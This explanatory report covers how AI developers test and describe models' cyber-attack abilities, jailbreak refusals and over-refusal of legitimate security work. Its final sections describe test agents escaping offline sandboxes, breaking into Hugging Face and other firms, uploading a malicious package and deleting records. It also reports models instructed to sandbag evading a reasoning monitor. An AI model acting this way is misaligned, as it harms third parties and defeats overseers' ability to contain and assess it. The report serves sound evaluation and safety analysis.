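# What AI companies say about hacking ability and refusals when they release a model

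## What do AI companies say about hacking when they release a model?

When AI companies release a new large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT and Claude, they publish an announcement with test scores, a long technical document on safety, and usually a page on who can have access to what. Hacking features prominently in all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, repeatedly claim that the new model is better than earlier ones at finding security flaws and turning them into working attacks, and that it refuses to help people who want to carry out an attack.

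Both claims arise because finding security flaws in a program takes much the same work whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), a post about its safety plans, that defence and offence "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". The same ability therefore makes a model both valuable to sell and dangerous.

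### The terms

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. The flaw was 27 years old, and anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use it to crash the machine remotely. It was also a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. An *exploit* is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Many bugs never lead to an exploit, and writing one is often how people find out whether a bug is serious. The most striking claims are about *hardened targets*, which are systems with their modern protections switched on, such as a current browser.

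Suppose a small online shop runs on free shop software. Its developer pastes the code of the password-reset page into a chatbot and asks, "Could someone use this page to get into another customer's account? Show me that it works." The developer wants proof because the fix can wait until next month only if nobody can use the flaw. A thief can download the same software and send the chatbot the same code and question. Security people call this a *dual-use request*. Telling the two askers apart requires information from outside the request, such as a verified identity, a history of earlier questions or a contract with the shop.

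A *refusal* happens when the model declines a request or a safeguard blocks it. Companies train the model to decline requests and also add *safeguard classifiers*, separate automated checks that read requests, answers or the model's internal signals and can stop a response. A blocked request may still get an answer from another model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up the safeguards so that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

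An *over-refusal* is the refusal of a legitimate request, such as one from the shop's developer. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so it gives little idea of how often the safeguards stop a professional tester.

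People always use a model in some *configuration*, meaning a set of refusals, classifiers and tools, and a level of access. The same model can behave very differently when any of these change. In June Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI, by contrast, tends to keep one name for a general model and vary what the model will do according to the customer's access, which makes it harder to tell which configuration a statement is about.

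A *system card* is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. A *risk framework* is a company's published rules for rating dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and the ratings relevant here are "High" and, above it, "Critical".

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made both claims when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. They are the first two items in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short list of what the company considers most important about the safety of the launch. OpenAI first wrote that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws and work out new ways to exploit them in "many well-protected systems", without a person guiding each step. That made it the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI then wrote that Astra resists *jailbreaks*,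 inputs designed to make a model give help it is meant to refuse, significantly better than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, in both short and long exchanges.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The claim about ability depends on "the right tools and access", which a casual user of ChatGPT may not have. The claim about refusals is a comparison with an older model, and such comparisons can make the new model look better than it is. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it chose the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly on them. To see whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI used an automated attacker that it had kept out of Astra's training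 to write half of the prompts.

OpenAI sees no tension between Astra's greater ability to do damage and its stronger protections. The overview links them with the word "Accordingly", presenting the protections as a response to the greater ability. The company was concerned both that a malicious person could use Astra to attack someone and that Astra could attack something on its own initiative. When a company describes a model as safer on hacking, it may mean either that the model refuses more requests or that it stays better within the limits of its assigned task. A model could improve at one without improving at the other.

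### Who hears which claim

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is for anyone who might use or buy the model. In it, OpenAI calls Astra the smartest and best-aligned model in the world ("aligned" means, roughly, acting as its makers and users intend). OpenAI lists cybersecurity among the fields in which the model leads, along with science and computer use. Near the mathematics results, it reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits.

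System cards suit more patient readers, such as researchers, officials and rivals' safety teams. OpenAI repeats the 100% score in Astra's card but adds that it may be too high, because the model may have learned about some of the old flaws during training. OpenAI has kept amending the card since the release, with corrections or additions on three dates in September alone. It also deliberately left some details out. The chapter on safeguards is a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership used the internal report in deciding that the safeguards were good enough for a launch.

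Access pages are aimed at security teams with a budget. On one, OpenAI advertises that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step simulation called "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts, up from 2 for GPT-5.5. On another, OpenAI offers verified defenders "more capable and permissive" tools in exchange for stronger verification and oversight. Permissiveness is part of what these customers pay for, although the safety documents treat it as a hazard.

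Most other people learn of the claims from the press. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) presented the release as an escalation in both the abilities of the company's models and the safeguards they need. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to offer Astra to paying ChatGPT customers within days, but to keep its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

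### From August 2025 to November 2026

The claims about ability grew quickly. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. The second model specialises in programming, so part of the jump may reflect specialisation rather than three months of general progress. OpenAI published the two figures together in December and announced that it would now plan as though each new model could reach the High level. It also promised a *vetted-access programme*, which would give approved security workers a version that refuses less. OpenAI has since retired its internal capture-the-flag test because recent models score too well on it to be told apart, so the two scores can't usefully be projected forward to Astra.

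OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic went further and limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that the model had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and other partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems. It had no plans to make the model generally available, and said that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

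Two months later, Anthropic had safeguards it considered good enough, and released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to the defenders. It said at the time that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world.

On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it was still developing. Axios reported that the company was delaying the release as a result. On 10 August, OpenAI announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it was launching a specialist model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and widening Daybreak, its vetted-access programme. It released Astra on 3 September.

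On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, at first only to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while keeping to the scope that researchers set. According to company figures reported by Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Four days later, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The two are again the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

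Within a year, it had become normal for companies to release one version of a model to the public and a less restricted one to people they had vetted. According to Shao, Google now also offers vetted defenders its leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber restrictions.

### The puzzle

In principle, a model can be able to break into a system and still decline to do so. The two claims seem odd together because of how the companies know they are true. OpenAI knows that Astra can write exploits because its testers told the model to write them and it did. A model that refused such requests could not have scored 100% on ExploitBench, which consists almost entirely of them. Yet OpenAI also knows that Astra resists misuse because it refused nine times in ten when testers tried to trick it into giving disallowed cyber help. Someone who typed one of these requests into ChatGPT that September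 would have got either the help they asked for or a refusal.

The two results may describe different configurations. OpenAI explains alongside its ExploitBench results that Astra's scores reflect Daybreak Blue, one of the access levels for approved defenders, and "not the default production configuration". Anthropic's practice of selling one model as both Fable and Mythos also suggests that the configurations differ. If so, both claims can be true, but the famous scores mainly describe what a model can do in a version that buyers of the public version don't get.

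The claims may also be meant to persuade different audiences. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity will reach $51.3 billion in 2026, nearly double the year before, and reports that OpenAI sees this market as an important way to gain more business customers. GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth security model of the year. Such customers want to hear that the model is highly capable, whereas governments and the public want to hear that it is under control. A company could choose its emphasis, or its test, to suit the audience and still make accurate statements. It would then remain unclear how much the scores mean outside the tests.

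It's also possible that the claims conflict, and that the public version helps attackers more and obstructs defenders more than the two claims together suggest. OpenAI expects any model built with current methods to have some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of forbidden request. Before releasing Astra, it found new ones that produced help with developing exploits, and it added protections against them. Even if every jailbreak failed, the problem with the shop's password page would remain, because a safeguard based on the request's wording must either help both the developer and the thief or refuse both. OpenAI warned its customers before the launch that the extra checks could slow or stop legitimate security work, and that it expected more of this disruption at first than it ultimately wants.

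## How do companies test whether a model can attack software?

Companies test hacking ability by giving the model a piece of software with a flaw in it, a computer to work on and a goal, usually to get its own code running on the target. They then check whether it succeeded. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through six automated tests of roughly this kind, had its own security experts supervise longer attempts on real products, and brought in outside testers.

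University researchers led the design of two of the most important tests, both from May 2026. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) collects 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) collects 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. In both tests, the model starts with a description of a flaw that the software's maintainers have already fixed, and must write a working exploit for it.

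### Running a test

The tester first has to pick a version of the model. A company produces many versions before a release, and they can differ a lot. Epoch AI, a research group, attributed part of a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview's abilities to these differences. Some of the people who were unimpressed had been talking about an earlier version, and assessments changed once testers tried the April version.

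The tester then decides how much the model may refuse. Wang and colleagues wanted to measure ability, so they ran their experiments through the companies' programmes for approved security researchers, with the outer filters off. The models still refused sometimes because of their training. GPT-5.4 declined to continue 36 times, and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 23 times. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2% of the runs before the model had used a tool. The model made no progress towards an exploit in the remaining runs, so a test with those settings would mostly have measured the filters.

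OpenAI says Astra's ExploitBench results used the Daybreak Blue access level, but it doesn't name the level used for each of its other hacking tests, which makes failed tasks harder to interpret. For several biology tests, OpenAI also reports the score with every refusal counted as a success, and for others it uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no trained refusals. It reports no such adjusted scores for cybersecurity. If Astra refused to write an exploit, the refusal probably counted as a failure.

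Next the tester has to isolate the model, since it is about to attack something. The target and the model's workspace usually run inside containers or virtual machines, which separate them from the rest of the computer. After agents running the ExploitGym benchmark had compromised another company's systems, OpenAI used an updated version that stays offline throughout and doesn't let the model install extra software. OpenAI says these limits make cheating harder and leave fewer ways to break out.

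Testers also have to give the model tools and limit how much work it can do. Lee and Brumley give every model the same six tools, including one for running commands and one for submitting an attempt. They also supply V8's source code, the maintainers' fix and the usual debugging programs, but no example of a working attack. Each model gets 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley count turns because a spending limit would penalise expensive models and a time limit would penalise models that happen to run on slow servers. Wang and colleagues set a time limit of two hours per task. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym, it replaced that limit with a cap on the amount of text the model could produce, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues.

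Software then checks the result, because a model's own report of success isn't good evidence. ExploitBench's checker creates new random values for every attempt and tests whether the exploit can read or change them, so a model can't pass by reusing an answer from an earlier run. ExploitGym hides a piece of text that the model can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. If the model submits the right text, a second AI agent reads the record of the run and judges whether the model used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 runs. The judge using GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and the one using Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

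The judge rejects many runs in which the model captured the hidden text. Mythos Preview captured it in 226 tasks, but only 157 counted as successes. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120. Often the model had found a more useful flaw near the intended one and switched to it. This spoils a controlled comparison, but it is still a concern for defenders. Lee and Brumley worry more about cruder tricks, such as reading the checker's secrets off the disk, which was possible in early prototypes. They blocked that trick, and they now automatically audit every record and read some themselves.

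Testers also repeat runs, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each flaw, OpenAI ran Astra five times, and both combined the best results from all attempts. Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two out of three runs on the flaws it fully exploited. Combining the best results helps show whether a model can do something at all, but it's a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed on the first try. ExploitGym's published results, however, come from a single attempt per task.

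### How partial progress counts

ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model gets the faulty code to run. In the higher tiers, it triggers the bug, gains some control inside V8's own protective sandbox, extends that control beyond the sandbox, and finally runs code of its choice. OpenAI pools Astra's five attempts at each flaw, and the flaw scores 100% if any attempt reaches the top tier. Otherwise, the score is the number of different steps the model demonstrated across the five attempts, divided by 16. The result is the average over the 41 flaws.

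The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel. The model gets credit only if it runs unauthorised code by exploiting the intended flaw.

Suppose three models take a test that asks them to exploit only four software flaws. "Full" means that the model ran its own code, and the other entries show how many of the 16 steps it completed.

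| | Flaw 1 | Flaw 2 | Flaw 3 | Flaw 4 | Score under ExploitBench's rule | Score under ExploitGym's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Full | 8 | 8 | 4 | 56% | 25% |
| Model B | Full | 12 | 12 | 8 | 75% | 25% |
| Model C | Full | Full | 2 | 2 | 56% | 50% |

Under ExploitBench's rule, Model A scores 100%, 50%, 50% and 25% on the four flaws, an average of 56%. Under ExploitGym's rule, it has solved one flaw out of four. Model B gets much further than A on the three exploits that neither finishes, but its ExploitGym score is the same. Model C finishes two exploits and barely starts the others, so it ties with A under ExploitBench's rule and scores twice as high under ExploitGym's.

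Partial credit is more useful for predicting what models will soon be able to do, since a model that completes 12 steps now may complete them all in its next release. The stricter rule is closer to what an attacker needs, because an incomplete exploit doesn't get anyone into a system. But Wang and colleagues point out that a skilled attacker could finish a model's incomplete attempt.

Both benchmarks showed clear differences between last spring's models. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview and eight generally available models. Nearly all of them could reach the faulty code for nearly every flaw. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the others did so in the main test, although GPT-5.5 did on one flaw when using OpenAI's own coding tool.

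With the standard protections off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 solved 120. When Wang and colleagues switched on protections such as V8's sandbox and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. An ExploitGym score is hard to interpret without knowing which protections were on. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

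### The perfect score

In September, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. Under the scoring rule, this means Astra ran its own code at least once on each of the 41 flaws. Four months earlier, the best model, Mythos Preview, had done so on 18. The comparison slightly favors Astra, which had five attempts per flaw while Mythos Preview had three.

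Researchers call it *contamination* when training data raises a test score, as OpenAI suspects happened here. OpenAI noticed a clear case in one task, where Astra had the description and fix for a V8 flaw from 2023. Astra failed to build a working exploit from them, then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that one to get its code to run.

ExploitBench's final check confirms that the model's code ran, but not which flaw the model used, so a model could pass by recalling an old flaw other than the one being tested. ExploitGym's judge is meant to reject such runs. Recalling an old flaw would still help an attacker whose target hasn't installed updates, but it wouldn't help against an up-to-date system. OpenAI's highest risk rating concerns the ability to attack up-to-date systems.

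OpenAI responded by building a newer test set with the same design, using 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra ran its own code on these at a much higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits, and it can't have remembered these from published reports because nobody had reported them.

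Contamination may explain Astra's perfect score on the old set, but it doesn't explain Astra's lead over Sol on the new one. The new set is small, however, and comes entirely from V8, one of the most heavily studied pieces of software in the world. A model could have learned a lot about attacking V8 in general from older material, so the new results are better evidence of how well Astra can attack V8 than of how well it can attack software that few people have written about.

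There was already some evidence that models do more than recall. In an account of Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, Anthropic quotes an analysis of one exploit, which found that no public information existed about the particular technique the model used.

Another way to prevent contamination is to keep the test secret. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) describes SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering whose programs and tasks are not released. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code its programmers wrote. Attackers and defenders both need to do it, for example to understand malware.

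SRE-Bench has 262 compiled programs, made from 19 originals that were developed privately, which protected the test from contamination. A model gets credit for a program only if it meets all six objectives. With four attempts per program, Astra solved all but two (99.2%), compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as much text. The test is already nearly too easy to distinguish Astra from later models.

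### Finding flaws instead of starting from them

SEC-bench Pro tests whether a model can find flaws in large JavaScript engines without a description of them, which attackers don't usually have. The version OpenAI ran has 183 confirmed vulnerabilities in V8 and Firefox's engine, SpiderMonkey. The model has to submit an input that triggers the flaw.

SEC-bench Pro's public checker runs the model's input against broken and repaired copies of the software, but OpenAI found that this couldn't reliably show whether the input had triggered the right flaw, which limited the scores any model could reach. OpenAI added a second AI agent to investigate the cause of each crash and suggested that the benchmark's maintainer do the same. Scores from before and after this change aren't directly comparable because they were graded differently.

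Sandbox Bench, OpenAI's own test, was much harder for Astra. Its 22 challenges are based on software like that in OpenAI's internal systems: programs that run other programs, programs that read files in various formats, and proxies that control what leaves a network. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, so Astra could have memorized almost nothing about them. Astra succeeded on 10 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol on one.

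Astra beat four of the five programs that run other programs, but only five of the 14 file readers and one of the three proxies. OpenAI uses the test to decide where to strengthen its first line of defence, and says that its security doesn't depend on these programs alone. The difference between 45% here and 100% on ExploitBench must come partly from the difficulty of the targets. But it also suggests that high scores on known flaws, with the fix supplied, overstate how reliably a model can attack software when nobody has told it where to look.

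### Attempts on real products

In most AI-assisted security research, a person tells the model where to look, contributes ideas and stops it from pursuing dead ends. OpenAI tested what Astra could do without this help. Its experts supervised several long attempts on widely used, hardened software, but were not allowed to contribute any knowledge or direction. They could intervene only to keep the work safe and to check the results.

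Astra received a goal, the target's source code, ready-made builds and standard research tools. It had web access, which the automated ExploitGym runs did not allow, and it could divide work among up to 64 subagents. OpenAI set Astra's reasoning effort to "Ultra".

One target was a browser. In 29 hours, Astra found several zero-days and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the protections in the version people use. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Opening a file in the browser was enough to let Astra run commands on the computer.

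The other target was an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several zero-days and used them to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. An attacker would already need access to the machine to do this. OpenAI reported the flaws to the maintainers, along with patches Astra had written. It hasn't named either product.

These results are stronger evidence than any benchmark score, because the targets were real and the flaws were new. For the browser, the stable-release result matters most, since the earlier success was against a weaker target than OpenAI had intended. But OpenAI describes only two successes and doesn't say how many targets it tried or how often Astra failed. Irregular, the outside security firm that tested Astra separately, also saw it break into real software but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened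 target. Most customers couldn't run dozens of agents for more than a day at the highest setting, though a well-funded attacker might be able to.

### Why the results are a lower bound

OpenAI describes its test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". A success proves that the model can do the task, but if it fails, someone else might still get it to succeed with better instructions, better tools or more time. The two May benchmarks contain several examples of how much such changes can affect results.

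The simplest factor is the time limit. When Wang and colleagues raised it from two hours to six, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Of the tasks Claude Opus 4.6 solved, it solved nearly all within the first half hour. A short test can therefore understate a strong model's ability while measuring a weaker model's quite accurately, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Across all models and runs, including the longer runs, Wang and colleagues counted 239 solved tasks, compared with 157 for the best single model in the two-hour test.

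Some models give up on tasks, which can lower their scores. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. When the researchers read the records, they found that Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it had decided that the flaw wasn't exploitable. Its lower score could reflect weaker exploitation skills or just a greater tendency to quit. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study that uses ExploitBench, addresses this problem by treating the rules of a run, including what happens when a model stops, as part of what the test measures.

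Lee and Brumley tried encouraging models during the test, using software that told a model to continue if it stopped early and reminded it to submit what it had. With this encouragement, the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained control inside V8 rose from 13 to 22. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same number fell from 16 to 8 because technical errors ended many more of its runs. Mythos Preview's results changed little, though it fully exploited two fewer flaws than before. No set-up brings out the best in every model, and a company with a few weeks before a launch can try only some set-ups.

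A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on two tests and hide that it was doing so. Neither test involved attacking software. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on a multiple-choice test about dangerous knowledge and none on a programming test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect sandbagging by Astra. Because Astra was following instructions, these results aren't evidence that it held back in the hacking tests, but they make a low score from a model like Astra weaker evidence of low ability than the same score from an older model.

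The lower bound applies only to what the model could do under the test's conditions, which are often easier than those of a real attack. ExploitBench gives the model the fix for the flaw, which shows it where to look, and targets V8 alone rather than a complete browser. ExploitGym's main results come from tests with protections turned off. Contamination can also push a score above what the model could do with unfamiliar software. Even though the model may be capable of a higher score on the benchmark, an attacker who faces an up-to-date system and has no description of a flaw may well do worse than the benchmark suggests.

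### What Anthropic and Google report

Anthropic's main test for Mythos Preview used Firefox 147. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in that version's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had fixed them in the next version. Anthropic asked its models to turn the flaws into working exploits. According to *Firefox 147*, a copy of the Mythos Preview card's section on the test, Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and gave each model five attempts per category, or 250 attempts. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code in 181 attempts (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29, while Opus 4.6 ran its own code in two (0.8%).

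Both models took the same test, so the set-up is unlikely to explain the jump from two to 181. But the target was Firefox's JavaScript engine in a test environment, without the sandbox that normally confines it or the browser's other outer defences, so a success doesn't amount to breaking into a Firefox user's computer. OpenAI's supervised test of a stable browser release was closer to that, although OpenAI reported only one such result, while Anthropic ran 250 trials.

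Anthropic also regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they can cause in each. The scale has five levels, and the highest is complete control over what the program does next. As in ExploitBench, a model gets partial credit.

By the time it published the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had added ExploitBench and ExploitGym to these two tests. It reported that Mythos 5.1 did at least as well as Mythos 5 across its cyber tests, and substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all of those in the card. Two of the leading companies now use the same public benchmarks, but their results are still hard to compare because each company chooses its own number of attempts, budget and tools. Even in the ExploitGym paper, Mythos Preview received slightly different instructions from the other models, and only a Claude-based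 judge checked its successes. Comparisons between two models from the same company, in the same document, are more reliable.

According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better at finding vulnerabilities and escaped the test sandbox fewer times. The outline of the commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the system card covers hacking ability in one chapter and safeguards in the next. This separation is reasonable because Anthropic sells the same model as both Mythos and Fable. A test of the model's ability with the safeguards off therefore applies to both products, but it doesn't show how much of that ability a Fable customer can use.

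Google organises its reporting around thresholds. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats cybersecurity as one of four areas in which a model might cause severe harm. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, Google disclosed that the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had reached the "alert threshold" for cyber abilities but not the critical level above it. Reaching the alert threshold means that a model is close enough to a dangerous level to need watching, but it doesn't show what the model can do.

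On public benchmarks in May, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and didn't run its own code by exploiting any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. All of this evidence is about models older than Gemini 4, so it's useful for understanding how Google reports but not very useful for judging how well its current models can hack.

### Tests that have worn out

A test stops being useful for ranking models when they all score near the top. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which uses known flaws in web applications. It had used both to decide whether a model had reached its "High" level. It also dropped VulnLMP in favour of the newer benchmarks and the expert-supervised attempts.

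Saturated tests, on which models score close to the maximum, can be misleading. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks in early comparisons of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were saturated, so the two models looked similar. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the difference became visible only with harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

ExploitBench has now reached the same point for Astra, less than four months after its publication, and SRE-Bench has almost done so in the first OpenAI system card to include it. Among the hacking tests that OpenAI ran itself and published exact scores for, Sandbox Bench leaves the most room for higher scores, with 12 of its 22 targets unbeaten. Outsiders can't run it because nearly all of its targets contain flaws that OpenAI is keeping confidential while the software's maintainers work on fixes.

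## What happened when models under test reached real systems?

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had weakened their usual safeguards for the tests, so the incidents are evidence of what those safeguards do and what other defences must handle.

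### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that only a few employees used. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other *agents*, copies of a model that act on their own through software tools. The research model did most of the damage. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the models involved had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", and that it had run them without the classifiers that stop customers from misusing its products. It called the research model "pre-release", but clarified a week later that it had never intended to release it.

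The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service. On 8 July they got online by exploiting a zero-day in that service. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke in using flaws in its systems and login credentials that people had accidentally left public.

OpenAI wrote in its later technical report that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production server processes. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. The agents also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

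Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. On 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff to an ExploitGym run. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

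Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Hugging Face then published its own reconstruction of the incident, which ran to 23 pages when Fortune (2026) printed it. Hugging Face corrected the reconstruction on 30 July to make clear that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part, according to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

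OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the break-in. In May, agents in training had started leaving one another messages through the package service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the service offline, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again the next day.

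### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar incidents. It reported three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. All three occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the security firm that also tested Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did have access.

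Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's automated security checks removed it, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

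Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had a similar name. It attacked the company in four runs, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one organisation's application, then stopped when it concluded that the organisation was real.

On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe as these four.

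The three organisations affected by Anthropic's models don't seem to have noticed, whereas Hugging Face detected the attack by OpenAI's agents. When Anthropic published its first report, it had contacted two of the three, and neither had detected anything. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic might not have started looking for such incidents if OpenAI's agents had attacked a less watchful company.

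Meta and Google have confirmed similar incidents. In August, CNN reported that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that the systems they were attacking were simulated, and the models repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning, so by Anthropic's account their mistake was understandable.

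By September, Anthropic thought it had put too much trust in what the models wrote. It had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of its run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the run, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

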